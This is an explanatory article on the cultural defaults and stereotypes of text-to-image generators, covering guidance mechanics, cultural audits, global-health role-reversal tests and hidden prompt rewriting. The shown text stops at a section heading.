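# How users work around the cultural defaults of generative AI

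## Prompts, defaults and cultural specification

Text-to-image systems turn a written description, the prompt, into a picture. When people ask for something that belongs to a particular culture, such as a wedding, a dish or a street, the picture is often Western, generic or stereotyped. Users then reword the request, add conditions, forbid things, switch language, or run the same prompt again. A work-around is any change a user makes to the prompt or the procedure to get what a plain request did not produce. A thread is a series of prompts in which one user pursues one intended output. Text generators also have cultural defaults, but most of the research on work-arounds concerns pictures.

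### From prompt to picture

Most image generators that researchers have studied are diffusion models, neural networks trained to remove noise from pictures. Generation starts from noise, a grid of random values, and the model removes a little of it at each step until a picture is left. Another network, the text encoder, converts the prompt into numbers. *Fingerprinting Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Collapsed Generation* (2026) writes this as c = E_text(p), where p is the prompt and c is the condition, the numbers that steer the noise removal.

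The strength of the steering is adjustable. In the usual method, classifier-free guidance, the model estimates the noise twice at each step, once with the prompt and once without it, and the system exaggerates the difference:

estimate used = estimate without prompt + w × (estimate with prompt − estimate without prompt)

A higher w pulls the picture closer to the words, usually at some cost in variety.

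The same prompt gives different pictures because the starting noise differs. A number called the seed determines the noise, and Hugging Face's *Reproducibility* explains that the software picks a new seed for every run unless the user fixes one. In an example from *Anchoring and Steering Diffusion* (2026), someone who wants five images of tulips draws five samples of noise and runs the same prompt from each. According to *Blending Concepts with Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025), the noise strongly influences colours and poses regardless of the prompt. It also affects how closely the picture follows the prompt. *Anchoring and Steering Diffusion* describes some samples that lead to a faithful image even under weak guidance, and others that drift away from the prompt under strong guidance. A user who gets a bad picture may therefore get a better one by trying again with the same words.

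But how much a new seed changes the image depends on the model. In *It's Never Too Late*, Harrington, Koepke and colleagues (2026) sampled repeatedly from two fast generators, SDXL-Turbo and Flux.1 [schnell], and found little variation for a fixed prompt. *Manifold-Constrained Noise Optimization for Diverse Diffusion Sampling* (2026) links the problem to models that developers have compressed to run in a few steps. A user who tries four seeds on such a model may get four nearly identical images.

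### What the prompt leaves open

The prompt "a living room" doesn't specify a country, decade, income or time of day, but the picture has to show a room that has all of these. The default is whatever the system produces for the details left open, which might be a pale sofa, a wooden floor and a large window. Defaults can also replace details the user did specify, and many of the problems start there. The default reflects the model prior, which is the probability the model assigns to each kind of output before the details of a prompt are taken into account. A user who adds "in Italy" is giving a cultural specification, the part of a prompt that states which culture, place or community the output should reflect, and in what detail.

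The following calculation, with invented numbers, shows how prior and specification interact. Image generators do not literally perform it, but it is a fair way to think about what they do.

| Kind of room | Share for "a living room" | How well "in Italy" fits it | Share for "a living room in Italy" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contemporary room that could be anywhere | 90% | 0.01 | 17% |
| Postcard villa with arches and terracotta | 8% | 0.50 | 75% |
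| Ordinary flat in an Italian city | 2% | 0.20 | 8% |

The last column is the product of the two before it, rescaled to total 100%. Adding "in Italy" makes the ordinary flat four times as likely, but it is still rare. The user will probably get the villa instead of the generic room. To get the flat, the user has to add words that fit the flat but not the villa.

Prompts can therefore be more or less specific. *CuRe* (2025), a benchmark of how well image systems depict cultural artefacts, uses prompts with different amounts of detail. One asks for "an image of jiaozi", another adds that jiaozi are a type of dumpling, another adds instead that they come from China, and the fullest includes both facts. Comparing the results shows how much the added details contribute.

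### Why a picture misses

Some prompts omit details that people familiar with the culture would expect to see. *CulturalFrames* (Nayak, Bhatia and colleagues, 2025) discusses the prompt "a bride and groom exchanging vows at their Hindu wedding", which doesn't mention the priest or the sacred fire, so a model may draw the couple without them. The obvious remedy is to add the missing details. The researchers tested this by having a language model spell out objects, family roles, setting and mood in 200 of their lowest-scoring prompts. An automatic score for the match between image and prompt rose from 7.3 to 8.4, but the size of the gain is uncertain because that score tracks human judgement only loosely (a rank correlation of 0.30).

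In other cases the model cannot render what the user names. *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026) describes prompting Stable Diffusion 3 for a Chundan Vallam, a racing boat from Kerala in India, and getting South Asian homes, people and food. The researchers then replaced the name with long descriptions. A description can help if the model does not usefully interpret the name but can still draw a long, narrow boat with many rowers. If it cannot draw such a boat, rewording will not help. Both cases count as inability, and the user can tell them apart only by trying again.

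The remaining possibility is substitution, where the system could do better but renders something else. Shi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Where Culture Fades*, tested this with two multilingual image models. They compared prompts that contained only a noun, such as "a traditional building" in Portuguese or Turkish, with prompts that added an explicit cultural phrase, and had vision-language models guess which of 15 cultures each picture showed. With the explicit phrase, the guesses were right for 44% of one model's pictures and 36% of the other's, well above the figures for the bare nouns. In the weaker model, they then switched off a few artificial neurons that responded to cultural wording. Its score fell from 36% to 8%, while switching off the same number at random lowered it only to 33%. They conclude that the models contain the cultural knowledge but the plain prompt fails to activate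 it.

That seems partly right. But more than half of the pictures were still wrong when the prompt named the culture, so inability probably explains part of the gap too. Whether the bare noun is a case of substitution at all depends on whether one expects a prompt written in Turkish to imply Turkish culture. A user who expects this will see a system failure, while someone else would say that the user forgot to write "Turkish".

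*CulturalFrames* gives a rough idea of how often images disappoint users only because the prompt left something out. Its 983 prompts cover greetings, etiquette, religion, family life and important dates in ten countries, and people from each country rated images from four models. In 44% of the ratings, the image was not rated a full match. Of those, 68% involved something the prompt stated and 49% something it implied (18% involved both). So users who write everything down will still meet many failures. Raters in Japan and Iran mostly complained about implied elements, while in Canada, Poland, Germany and Brazil about two thirds of the comments concerned stated ones.

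The distinction between what users state and what they leave unstated is also less clear than the percentages suggest. "Iranian", "Brazilian", "Chinese" and "Japanese" were among the words that raters most often marked as badly depicted. Users had stated the nationality but not the details that would have made a scene look Iranian, for example.

### Why users cannot easily tell

Image generators return a picture even when they have no association for a term in the prompt. Simonen, Kiviniemi and colleagues (2025), in *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation*, studied what happens in such cases on Midjourney, a commercial generator. For example, "pagpag", a Tagalog word for a dish of scavenged leftovers, can produce a painting of a woman with a cloud across her face. The researchers call pictures like this one, which recur across unrelated prompts, "default images". A user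 who has seen the picture before can infer that the generator didn't recognize the word, but a newcomer gets no error message, only an odd and perhaps attractive painting.

Most failures are less obvious. In *The Metacognitive Demands and Opportunities of Generative AI*, Tankelevitch, Kewenig and colleagues (2023) write that a user who gets a poor output must work out whether the prompt was unclear, the settings were wrong, the system is bad at this kind of task, or the result was bad luck. Each cause calls for a different next step. The user should repeat the prompt unchanged if the result was bad luck, but doing so wastes time if the prompt was unclear.

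Dutoit and Caramiaux (2026), in *Exploring Normativity in Stable Diffusion*, watched 14 creative practitioners, nearly all new to such tools, run into the model's defaults. One task was to illustrate a news story about a man in his forties who visits national parks with his grandmother, who is in her nineties. Stable Diffusion often left the man out or drew him as old as the woman. The model can surely draw a man of forty, so this looks like a default replacing what the prompt specified, but perhaps the model cannot draw that pairing in one picture. Participants guessed that their prompts were too long, since the images left out many of the details. Shorter prompts then brought back the white hair, the glasses and the cane.

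A user could in principle run tests, and one participant did, repeating the same words and looking for what stayed constant. But a reworded prompt normally comes with new random noise, so either change could be the cause of a better picture. Fixing the seed keeps the noise the same, where the product allows it. In some products, a language model also rewrites the prompt before the image model receives it. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (2026) compares images generated from the original and revised prompts, but a user who sees only the final picture cannot make that comparison.

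### Starting afresh or carrying on

The effect of retrying a prompt depends on whether the system keeps anything from earlier attempts. Some systems generate each image from scratch. De Groote and Riccio (2026) deliberately chose such a platform for *Artists’ Strategies to Circumvent Representational Biases and Censorship in Text-to-Image Generation*, because users who cannot adjust a picture bit by bit have to put their whole strategy into words. A user who has got the right clothes and now wants a different background must ask for everything again, and may lose the clothes. Keeping the seed helps somewhat, since similar prompts with the same noise tend to keep the pose and composition.

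Other systems edit an existing picture or carry on a conversation. OpenAI's *Image generation* gives an example in which the user asks for a cat hugging an otter, then follows up with "Now make it look realistic". That second prompt would be useless on a system that starts afresh each time, because the system would have no earlier picture to change. With editing, the user can name just the one thing that is wrong, and OpenAI's *GPT-Image-2.6 prompting guide* advises saying what should change and what must stay the same. But an edit that preserves the good parts of a picture can also preserve a stereotyped room, light or pose that the user didn't mention, and then starting over may be quicker.

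Users can reach both modes through the same text box. By default, OpenAI lets the model decide whether to edit the image in the conversation or generate a new one, but developers can force either. If a user asks for a different hat and the street also changes, the model may have edited too much of the image, or it may have generated a new one.

### How researchers study work-arounds

Think-aloud sessions, in which participants say what they are thinking while they work, can help explain why someone changed a word in a prompt. de Groote and Riccio used the method with ten artists because people interviewed afterwards forget their first reactions or revise them. They also saved the prompts and images to sort later into problems with the pictures and strategies for getting round those problems. The artists picked subjects they expected the system to get wrong, so the sessions provide plenty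 of evidence about how people respond to failure but none about how common it is.

Interviews and focus groups reach more people but lose some of that closeness. Mahdavi Goloujeh, Sullivan and Magerko (2024), in *Is It AI or Is It Me?*, interviewed 19 existing users about how they write, judge and refine prompts. Qadri, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *AI's Regimes of Representation*, showed images to 36 participants with knowledge of Pakistan, India or Bangladesh. Their judgments are good evidence of cultural fidelity, meaning how well people who know a culture think an output represents it. But the researchers did not vary the wording systematically, which they acknowledge limits what they can infer about why a given representation appeared.

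Prompt logs record what people type when no researcher is watching. Simonen and colleagues released a large set of 189,432 Midjourney prompts with about 758,000 images. But logs don't record the image the user had in mind, or show whether a thread stopped because the user succeeded or gave up.

Controlled experiments avoid this problem by fixing the goal. *A Picture is Worth a Thousand Prompts?* (2025) studies a task in which people edit a prompt to recreate a target image, so a similarity measure can show whether each revision brought them closer. However, the goal is someone else's picture, and the measure captures resemblance to that picture rather than fidelity to a culture. Other experiments, such as the one by Shi and colleagues, leave the user out and change one element of the prompt at a time, which is the best way to find out what a particular phrase does.

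Audits run a fixed set of prompts through one or more systems and score the results. They are the right way to measure how often a default appears, and *CulturalFrames* is one of the more careful ones. But its three raters per image agreed only modestly about how well the image matched the prompt (0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), partly because people from the same country can reasonably expect different things from a picture of a wedding. It also generated only one image per model for each prompt, so its failure rates cover first attempts, before any user has tried to fix the result.

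## Why a model can depart from a culture named in the prompt

The calculation about Italian living rooms in the previous section is an application of Bayes' rule:

p(image | prompt) ∝ p(prompt | image) × p(image)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The term p(prompt | image) measures how probable the prompt would be as a description of the image. The last term, p(image), is the model prior.

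### Prior against prompt

Suppose a user asks for a Japanese kitchen and has an ordinary one in mind, like one in an Osaka home. Suppose also, using invented numbers, that default images outnumber these target images 50 to 1, and that a target image is 20 times as likely as a default image to be described as "Japanese". Adding the word raises the odds of target to default from 1:50 to 20:50, so the target appears in 20 cases out of 70, or about 29% of the time.

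Without the word, the target would have appeared only 2% of the time, so the word has had a large effect. But a user who generates a single image will probably get the default and may conclude that the word did nothing. A user who generates four independent images has a 74% chance of seeing the target at least once. For a single image to show the target 90% of the time, the prompt would have to multiply the target's odds by 450.

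The fit term may also explain why naming a culture so often produces clichés. Someone who photographs a kitchen for a property website in Osaka has little reason to caption it "Japanese", while a tourist who photographs a tea house might well use the word. If captions in the training data follow this pattern, "Japanese" fits the tea house much better than the kitchen, even though far more people in Japan use kitchens like that one than tea houses.

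That account of captions is a guess, but a small test of ChatGPT from December 2025 hints at something similar. BMJ Group's *Images do not align with medical workforce statistics* describes 24 images of doctors that a researcher generated with prompts mentioning the UK, the US or the NHS (Britain's health service). Minor changes in wording considerably altered who appeared in the images. The researcher suggests that the NHS images may reflect what is demographically distinctive about the NHS workforce more than its actual proportions.

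### Strengthening the prompt

The weight w in classifier-free guidance, the steering rule from the previous section, makes the prompt count for more. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, trained a single network to make both of the noise estimates that the rule compares, by deleting the description from a random share of the training examples. (Deleting it from 10% or 20% of them worked about equally well, and 50% worked worse.)

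The link with Bayes' rule lies in the difference between the two estimates. If both were exact, the difference would show how to change the picture so that the prompt became a more probable description of it. Exaggerating the difference then amounts to raising the fit term to a power:

guided probability of the image ∝ p(image) × p(prompt | image)^w

At w = 1, this is Bayes' rule with no extra guidance. Ho and Salimans caution that real networks give inexact estimates, so the relation is only approximate, though still useful. In the Japanese example, setting w = 2 squares the factor of 20, so the odds become 400:50 and the target's share rises from 29% to 89%.

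That looks like a cure, but the example contains only one kind of Japanese kitchen. In the Italian example, two kinds of room fit the prompt, and one fits better than the other. Applying the same formula to the earlier numbers gives this:

| Kind of room | w = 1 | w = 2 | w = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contemporary room that could be anywhere | 17% | 0.4% | under 0.1% |
| Postcard villa with arches and terracotta | 75% | 96% | 98% |
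| Ordinary flat in an Italian city | 8% | 4% | 2% |

Stronger guidance almost eliminates the generic room. It also makes the ordinary flat rarer, because squaring the fit scores (0.50 for the villa and 0.20 for the flat) widens the villa's advantage from 2.5 times to more than 6 times. A user who raises the guidance to escape a generic default may therefore get a stereotype instead.

Ho and Salimans measured the loss of variety using categories of objects and animals, not cultures. They generated 50,000 small pictures at each of many settings of w, from 1 to 5 (0 to 4 in their notation). In one model, the Inception score, which is higher when an image classifier can confidently name what a picture shows, rose from 54 to 260 over that range. But FID, which measures how much a set of generated pictures differs from real ones, worsened from 1.8 to 26. Individual pictures became easier to recognise,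 while the set became less varied and less like real pictures. Strongly guided pictures also had saturated colours.

Ho and Salimans's illustration with three artificial classes is probably the most relevant to culture. As guidance increased, the samples from each class moved away from the other classes and crowded into smaller regions. *Diffusion Models without Classifier-free Guidance* (2025) describes a similar result with two classes, where guidance removed outliers and concentrated the samples in the centre of the data. If cultures behave like these classes, strong guidance should produce Japanese pictures that are unmistakably Japanese and very similar to one another. Ho and Salimans warn that losing variety could do harm where some parts of the data are already underrepresented.

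### Words the model does not recognise

If the model has no association for a word, p(prompt | image) is about the same for every image, so guidance has no effect to amplify and the result depends on the prior alone. The "default images" that Simonen and colleagues found on Midjourney are probably examples of this.

The researchers wrote 130 short prompts that they expected the generator not to recognise, including invented names, misspelt words, web addresses and everyday words in Finnish and Tagalog, such as "hevonen" (horse) and "gubat" (forest). They generated four images for each prompt with a fixed seed and sorted the 520 results by eye. Ten pictures kept recurring, among them a woman with a bird on her head in place of a hat. The Tagalog words for child, dog and fire produced overlapping sets of these default images.

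Some edits to the prompt change these pictures. When the researchers added "in the style of cubism" to "kinkku", the Finnish word for ham, they got the same motif in a cubist style. New seeds produced different default images that shared some motifs. In longer prompts, the words the generator recognised determined the picture, and the default image disappeared. Someone who includes a dish the generator doesn't recognise in a long, otherwise ordinary prompt will therefore probably get a competent picture without the dish.

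Such omissions are easy to miss. Simonen and colleagues showed 48 people a prompt for a woman with a raven on her head, next to an image generated with a nonsense word in place of "raven". The average satisfaction was 4.9 out of 7, slightly higher than the 4.6 for an image generated from the exact prompt. The average fell to 2.6 when the nonsense word replaced "leaves and flowers", a more obvious omission. Most people know what a raven looks like, so a missing garment or ritual object from an unfamiliar culture would presumably be even harder to notice.

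It is unclear how common default images are. In the Midjourney logs, 4.84% of the images belonged to clusters of images that looked alike despite unrelated prompts. But the researchers kept only prompts of up to 25 characters, and short prompts leave more of the image to the model's prior. They expect newer models with larger vocabularies to produce fewer default images.

### How far a cultural phrase moves the output

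Image models do have associations for "Japanese" and "Turkish", so for most users the word has some effect, but not enough. Shi and colleagues built CultureBench to measure that effect and used it in their comparison of bare nouns and cultural phrases. The dataset contains 7,932 samples from 15 language and region groups. The team collected photographs through web searches, and experts removed those they considered stereotyped. Each photograph has two captions in the local language. In one Russian pair, one caption describes a carved silver enamel storage jar and the other a "Russian-style" one.

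When the prompts contained only the noun, automatic judges identified the intended culture in 9% to 25% of the images, depending on which of six models made them, compared with about 6% for random guessing. The typical failure was a correct object without any regional style, such as a generic silver milk jug. Explicit phrases produced the higher scores reported in the previous section for two of the models, AltDiffusion and PEA-Diffusion.

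The judges are probably not the main reason for the low scores. In a test with real photographs, they matched pictures to cultures correctly 92% of the time, compared with 94% for human experts, although the test offered only four photographs to choose from. A bigger problem is that some explicit prompts add more than the name of a culture. The Ukrainian pair contrasts a bandura, a Ukrainian stringed instrument, with "a traditional zither", so the word "Ukrainian" alone might have achieved less. The Italian pair similarly contrasts pasta with noodles.

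The researchers looked for where cultural wording takes effect in the text encoder, which processes a prompt in a series of layers. In each layer, they measured the attention between the cultural phrase and the noun, meaning how strongly the network links them. The difference between explicit and bare prompts peaked in the 14th layer in AltDiffusion and the 16th in PEA-Diffusion. They then applied a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a layer's activity down into many features, only a few of which are active at any time. They scored each feature by multiplying how often it responded to cultural wording by how strongly, and discarded features that also responded strongly to bare nouns. Only a few features remained for each culture, and these differed between cultures.

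When the team switched off these features in AltDiffusion, accuracy fell from 44.5% to 12%, similar to the effect in PEA-Diffusion described in the previous section. With the same neutral English prompt and seed, activating the features for different countries produced visibly different styles of traditional clothing.

The researchers proposed two fixes based on this finding. One amplifies the cultural features during generation and needs no retraining. The other adds a small trained module to the culture-sensitive layer and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. The table compares both with simply naming the culture in the prompt.

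| Prompt and treatment | AltDiffusion | PEA-Diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Bare noun | 23% | 22% |
| Bare noun, cultural features amplified | 30% | 34% |
| Bare noun, trained module added | 33% | 37% |
| Explicit cultural phrase, no fix | 44% | 36% |

So an explicit phrase works about as well as the better fix in one model and clearly better in the other. This helps users, who can type a phrase but usually cannot alter a layer. The phrase raised accuracy by two thirds in one model and nearly doubled it in the other, so the models only partly resist the named culture. The team reports the fixes only for bare nouns, so it is unclear whether combining a fix with an explicit phrase would work better still.

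The test also has a weakness as a measure of cultural fidelity, because the judge has to recognise the culture from the picture alone. A tea house would pass, but an ordinary kitchen in Osaka would fail. As the researchers increased the amplification, the pictures showed more prototypical features of the target culture and the score rose, until it dropped at the highest setting. Fifty experts in cultural studies rated the adjusted images as closer to the target culture than those of other models (77.6 against 60.4 for the next best). That is some reassurance, although a stereotype can also look close to the target culture.

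### Misses by model and country

*CulturalFrames* instead relies on people from each country, and asks them about stereotypes separately. Nayak and colleagues started from statements in Cultural Atlas, an educational resource on social customs. According to the atlas, for example, Indians greet the eldest person first and may touch an elder's feet. A language model turned these statements into prompts, including one about grandchildren touching their grandfather's feet at an Indian temple. The researchers kept the prompts that most of the local annotators approved. Annotators then rated each image as a full match (1), a partial match (0.5) or no match (0).

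Raters found a problem with something the prompt stated in about 30% of all ratings, and with something it only implied in about 22%. The previous section gave these as shares of only the ratings below a full match.

Among the four models, which date from 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's GPT-Image had the highest average match at 0.85, followed by Google's Imagen 3 at 0.79 and the open models Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large at 0.66 and Flux at 0.63. GPT-Image's errors were split about evenly between stated and implied elements, while errors with stated elements formed the largest share in the two open models. The words of the prompt seem to have more influence in GPT-Image, and a larger share of its remaining errors seem to concern things the user did not write down.

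Models that matched the prompt better did not produce fewer stereotypes. Annotators flagged 10% to 16% of the images as stereotyped, depending on the model. Flux had the lowest rate although it matched the prompt worst, and the commercial models did worse than the open ones in six of the ten countries. One possible explanation is that following the word "Iranian" more closely moves a model towards the most recognisable Iranian picture. But the models differ in many other ways. Imagen 3, for example, expands prompts by default, which may add stereotypes.

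Imagen 3 returned no image for 290 of the 983 prompts, mainly because of rules against depicting children. The model comparison covers only prompts for which all four systems produced images, so it probably underrepresents family scenes.

GPT-Image matched the prompt best in every country, followed by Imagen 3. Stable Diffusion beat Flux except in Germany, Poland and Iran. Complaints from India, China and South Africa were about evenly divided between stated and implied elements, while those from Chile were more often about implied ones.

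The annotators' comments suggest that naming a country in a prompt can push a picture towards a stereotype or barely change it. For Asian countries, annotators often described stereotypes and misrepresented traditions and religious practices. European and South American annotators struggled to find anything specific to their country in the pictures, and for African settings annotators complained of generic or Westernised scenes. A computer comparison of Imagen 3's pictures fits these comments, since the images for Asian countries formed distinct groups and the others did not. Adding "Japanese" to a prompt may therefore move a picture a long way towards a cliché, while adding "Polish" may hardly change it. A user in Warsaw would then need to add stronger cultural cues, and a user in Tokyo would need to steer the picture away from the cliché.

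### Reversing the roles in global-health pictures

The prior applies to whole pictures, so a combination can be rare even if each of its parts is common. In 2023, the social scientist Arsenii Alenichev and colleagues encountered this problem when they tried to reverse a familiar image from aid campaigns, in which a white doctor helps poor Black children. According to the Ethox Centre, a bioethics institute at Oxford, they asked Midjourney 5.1 for images of Black African doctors or traditional healers giving medicine, vaccines or care to sick white children.

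Michigan Public's *AI was asked to create images of Black African docs* (2023) reports that the generator could show Black African doctors or suffering white children, but failed when Alenichev's team asked for both together. In more than 350 images, the children were almost always Black, and Alenichev estimated that the doctors were white in 22. When the team tried more specific requests, 148 of 150 images of HIV patients showed Black patients, and 25 of 152 images of traditional healers showed white men in beads and bold prints. Overall, only one image showed a Black figure tending to a white child, and that child wore several beaded necklaces.

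Alenichev, Kingori and colleagues (2024), in *The elephant in the room*, trace such results to the pictures that generators presumably learn from, including decades of aid photography, films and tourist advertising. Their prompt "doctors help children in Africa" once produced an elephant as the doctor. They argue that this was predictable from how people have long depicted the continent, and that correcting the training data would be only a short-term fix.

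The prior explains the 22 images with white doctors well, because in those the generator swapped the roles assigned in the prompt. It explains the rest less well. If only 22 of more than 350 images had white doctors, most of the others must have shown Black doctors with Black children, which does not fit the white-saviour picture. Perhaps the generator applied "Black African" to everybody instead of only to the doctors.

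Another test by the same team suggests the same. Africa Is a Country's *When a black viking meets a black slave trader* (2024) reports that the prompt "British empire colonizes Africa" made Midjourney 5.2 depict both the colonisers and the colonised as Black. Historical pictures of the British Empire give little reason to expect Black colonisers. Prompts that mix Black and white people but have no link to aid or Africa, such as Black chefs with white waiters, would help distinguish between the two explanations. Alenichev made clear that the 2023 exercise was not a rigorous study.

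In December 2025, The Guardian's *Google’s AI Nano Banana Pro accused of generating racialised ‘white saviour’ visuals* reported the same theme in images from a generator that Google had just released. Dozens of attempts with the prompt "volunteer helps children in Africa" produced, with two exceptions, a white woman surrounded by Black children, often with grass-roofed huts behind them. The prompt doesn't mention the volunteer's race, so the results show a strong default but not whether the system would have followed an explicit instruction.

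Alenichev returned to the role reversal in a panel talk in February 2026. *Artificial intelligence, real racism* (Sadki, 2026), an account by another panel member, reports that Midjourney again failed to produce Black African doctors helping white children from a plain request. A complex prompt finally worked, but as Alenichev continued from that image, the pictures began to "drift towards whiteness", until the doctor was white and the children were Black. If that is typical, a user can get one successful picture without having overcome the default. The account is second-hand and gives neither counts nor the version of Midjourney, so it can't show whether the reversal has become easier since 2023.

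## How hidden prompt rewriting changes a request

In many commercial products, a language model rewrites the user's prompt before the image model receives it. This step, known as prompt revision, can introduce a stereotype or contradict what the user wrote.

### From the user's words to the picture

OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), a published account of the model's behaviour and risks, describes an early version of the process. When users asked ChatGPT for a picture, the language model GPT-4 wrote the prompt for the image generator, DALL·E 3. If the request was vague, GPT-4 added details to make the picture more compelling. It also removed the names of public figures, described branded objects generically and gave people specific attributes.

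*Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, by Aleksandra Urman and colleagues, includes examples of what a rewriter adds when the prompt names a country.

| User's prompt | System | Some of what the rewrite added |
|---|---|---|
| A person doing sports in Egypt | DALL·E 3 | A run along the Nile, with pyramids in the background |
| An opposition politician in Australia | DALL·E 3 | The Sydney Opera House and a koala in a eucalyptus tree |
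| A lawyer in Finland | GPT-Image 1.5 | Snow-dusted buildings and a Finnish flag motif |
| A person dressed for a party in Morocco | Imagen 4 | A gold-embroidered silk kaftan and a lavish house with ornate tilework |

An image model that follows its instructions perfectly will draw the koala. The user sees only the picture and will probably blame the image model.

In the first section's example, a user who wanted an ordinary Italian flat needed words that fit the flat but not the postcard villa. The rewriters tend to add words that fit the villa instead. For example, "terracotta" is among the ten words that most distinguish the rewrites for Italy in both DALL·E 3 and Imagen 4.

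The same request can also produce several rewrites. Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter* gives an example in which someone requests two paintings of a raccoon in formal clothes, and the system writes a different prompt for each. One specifies a tuxedo and a dramatic shadow, and the other a black jacket and a proud posture. Two pictures from the same words may therefore differ because of the rewriting as well as the starting noise, so fixing the seed may not make them comparable.

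### Which providers show or limit the rewrite

Developers can see more of this rewriting than ordinary users can. Providers that disclose rewritten prompts do so through their APIs, which let other software send requests to a model. According to Urman and colleagues, the web interfaces do not show the rewritten prompts.

OpenAI offers developers two ways to generate images. In the conversational one, a language model always revises the prompt, and OpenAI returns the revised text in a data field. Developers can choose which model revises the prompt, but the documentation describes no way to turn revision off. In OpenAI's example, the original prompt asks for a "gray tabby cat hugging an otter with an orange scarf". The revised prompt puts the scarf on the otter and makes both animals "cute and friendly". A user who wanted the scarf on the cat would have to read the data field to find out what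 went wrong.

The other route sends the prompt straight to the image model. OpenAI's *Images* states that the company's current family of image models returns no revised prompt on this route. Either the prompt isn't revised or the revision could be hidden. The newest models also plan the picture before drawing it. A "complexity" setting controls how much they plan, with "high" as the default, and OpenAI warns that high complexity can introduce unwanted changes. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) also describes a "thinking mode", in which the system reasons and searches the web before it turns a basic prompt into an image. While planning, the model may therefore make some of the choices that a rewriter used to make in readable text.

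Google gives developers more control over Imagen by letting them switch off its rewriter, which is on by default. Google Cloud warns that switching it off may affect image quality and how well the images match the prompt. If the rewriter stays on, the system returns the rewritten text only when the original prompt has fewer than 30 words, so users who write a longer description to avoid a stereotype cannot check how the rewriter changed it. Urman and colleagues write that users typically cannot disable prompt revision, but Google Cloud lists the version of Imagen 4 they studied among those whose rewriter can be switched off.

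Other providers handle prompt rewriting differently. xAI, which makes the Grok models, stopped returning its rewritten prompts around March 2026. Microsoft's *Prompt transformation* limits rewriting to models that return the revised text, and Microsoft retired one of those models, DALL·E 3, that same month. Venice, a smaller provider, rewrites prompts sent through its API only if the developer turns the feature on, according to its *Prompt Enhancement*.

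### How the WORLDVIEW audit works

Most studies of cultural bias examine only the final picture, so their results cannot show whether a stereotype came from the rewriter or the image model. Urman and colleagues built a set of prompts called WORLDVIEW to separate the two.

The team began with 280 short English descriptions of everyday things, such as "a living room", with 20 for each of 14 topics, including housing, politics, holidays, policing and advertising. Researchers from 12 national backgrounds helped write them. The team then translated each description into the language of a place and added the place's name, so "a living room" became "a living room in Italy", written in Italian. Native speakers checked the translations. Some places appear with more than one language, such as Switzerland with German, French and Italian, and India with English and Hindi. With 31 pairings of language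 and place, and the 280 originals, which name no place, there are 280 + 280 × 31 = 8,960 prompts.

The team ran the full set of prompts through DALL·E 3 in January 2025, Imagen 4 in March 2026 and GPT-Image 1.5 in April 2026, and collected the images and the rewritten prompts. DALL·E 3 and Imagen translated every prompt into English as they rewrote it, while GPT-Image left about half of its rewrites in other languages. So when a user writes to DALL·E 3 in Finnish, hoping for a more Finnish picture, the image model receives an English prompt.

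### Markedness

The first score, markedness, measures how far the rewrite for a named place departs from the rewrite of the same prompt with no place named:

markedness(p, m, c) = 1 − cos( e(p, m, ∅), e(p, m, c) )

Here p is the prompt, m is the system, c is the pairing of language and place, and ∅ means the prompt names no place. The function e converts the rewritten text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings. The cosine (cos) is 1 when two lists point in the same direction, so identical rewrites score 0, and the score rises as the rewrites differ more in meaning. The team averages the scores over all prompts for each pairing.

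The US had the lowest markedness in all three systems (0.21 to 0.31), followed by the UK (0.24 to 0.35) and then Germany. Finland, with prompts in Finnish, had the highest, at up to 0.47 in DALL·E 3, and Middle Eastern and North African places were only slightly lower. The length of the rewrites explained less than 0.1% of the variation.

The paper notes that high markedness isn't a fault in itself, because a living room in Cairo should differ from one in Ohio. The score is more useful for identifying the default. When a user names no place, the rewritten prompt is closest to the one the rewriter would produce for the US.

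### Flattening

The second score measures flattening, the reduction of a culture to a few motifs used whatever the topic. For each pairing, the team listed the content words that appeared in the rewrites but not in the original prompts, leaving out place names. They then scored each word by how often the system added it for that pairing and how rarely for others. (This is TF-IDF, a standard measure from information retrieval.) Two quantities follow:

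prevalence = distinctive added words ÷ all different added words

spread = prompts that received at least one of the ten most distinctive words ÷ all prompts

flattening = (prevalence + spread) ÷ 2

A word counts as distinctive if it scores above the 75th percentile for that system. If a rewriter adds 1,000 different words to the prompts about a country and 200 of them are distinctive, the prevalence is 0.20. If at least one of the top ten words appears in 252 of the 280 prompts, the spread is 0.90. The flattening score is the average of the two, (0.20 + 0.90) ÷ 2 = 0.55.

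The highest scores arose in roughly this way. Finland with Swedish prompts reached 0.55 in GPT-Image, and all three Swiss pairings scored above 0.48 in every system. In these Swiss and Nordic cases, only 15% to 22% of the added words were distinctive, but at least one of the top ten appeared in 77% to 96% of the prompts. The US, Germany and Romania had the lowest averages. The rewriters also added distinctive words for Romania, China and Ukraine, but mostly to prompts where they were relevant.

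The formula uses an ordinary average, which doesn't penalise imbalance between prevalence and spread, although the researchers chose it for that purpose and write that only high values of both together indicate flattening. A geometric mean (the square root of the product) would penalise imbalance, and would cut the score in the example from 0.55 to 0.42. The Swiss and Finnish scores therefore mainly reflect spread. Spread is arguably more important for users, since it shows how often the same few motifs turn up in unrelated requests.

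The added words are easier to interpret than the scores. For Finland, the rewriters added "snow", "pine", "birch" and "northern" even to prompts about advertising, politics or family life. For Switzerland, they added "alps", "chalet" and, in some systems, "chocolate" or "fondue". Imagen's most distinctive words for Switzerland include "lederhosen" when the prompts are in French or Italian. The rewriters added pyramids and pharaohs for Egypt, and deserts and palms for Saudi Arabia.

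The team reports that these patterns recur across all three systems, with some differences. "Sombrero" and "mariachi" are among the top ten words for Mexico in DALL·E 3 and Imagen but not in GPT-Image, which favours papel picado (cut-paper banners), Talavera pottery and murals. These are more specific, but a user who wants a picture of a tax office in Monterrey may not want them either.

### Testing whether the rewrite changes the picture

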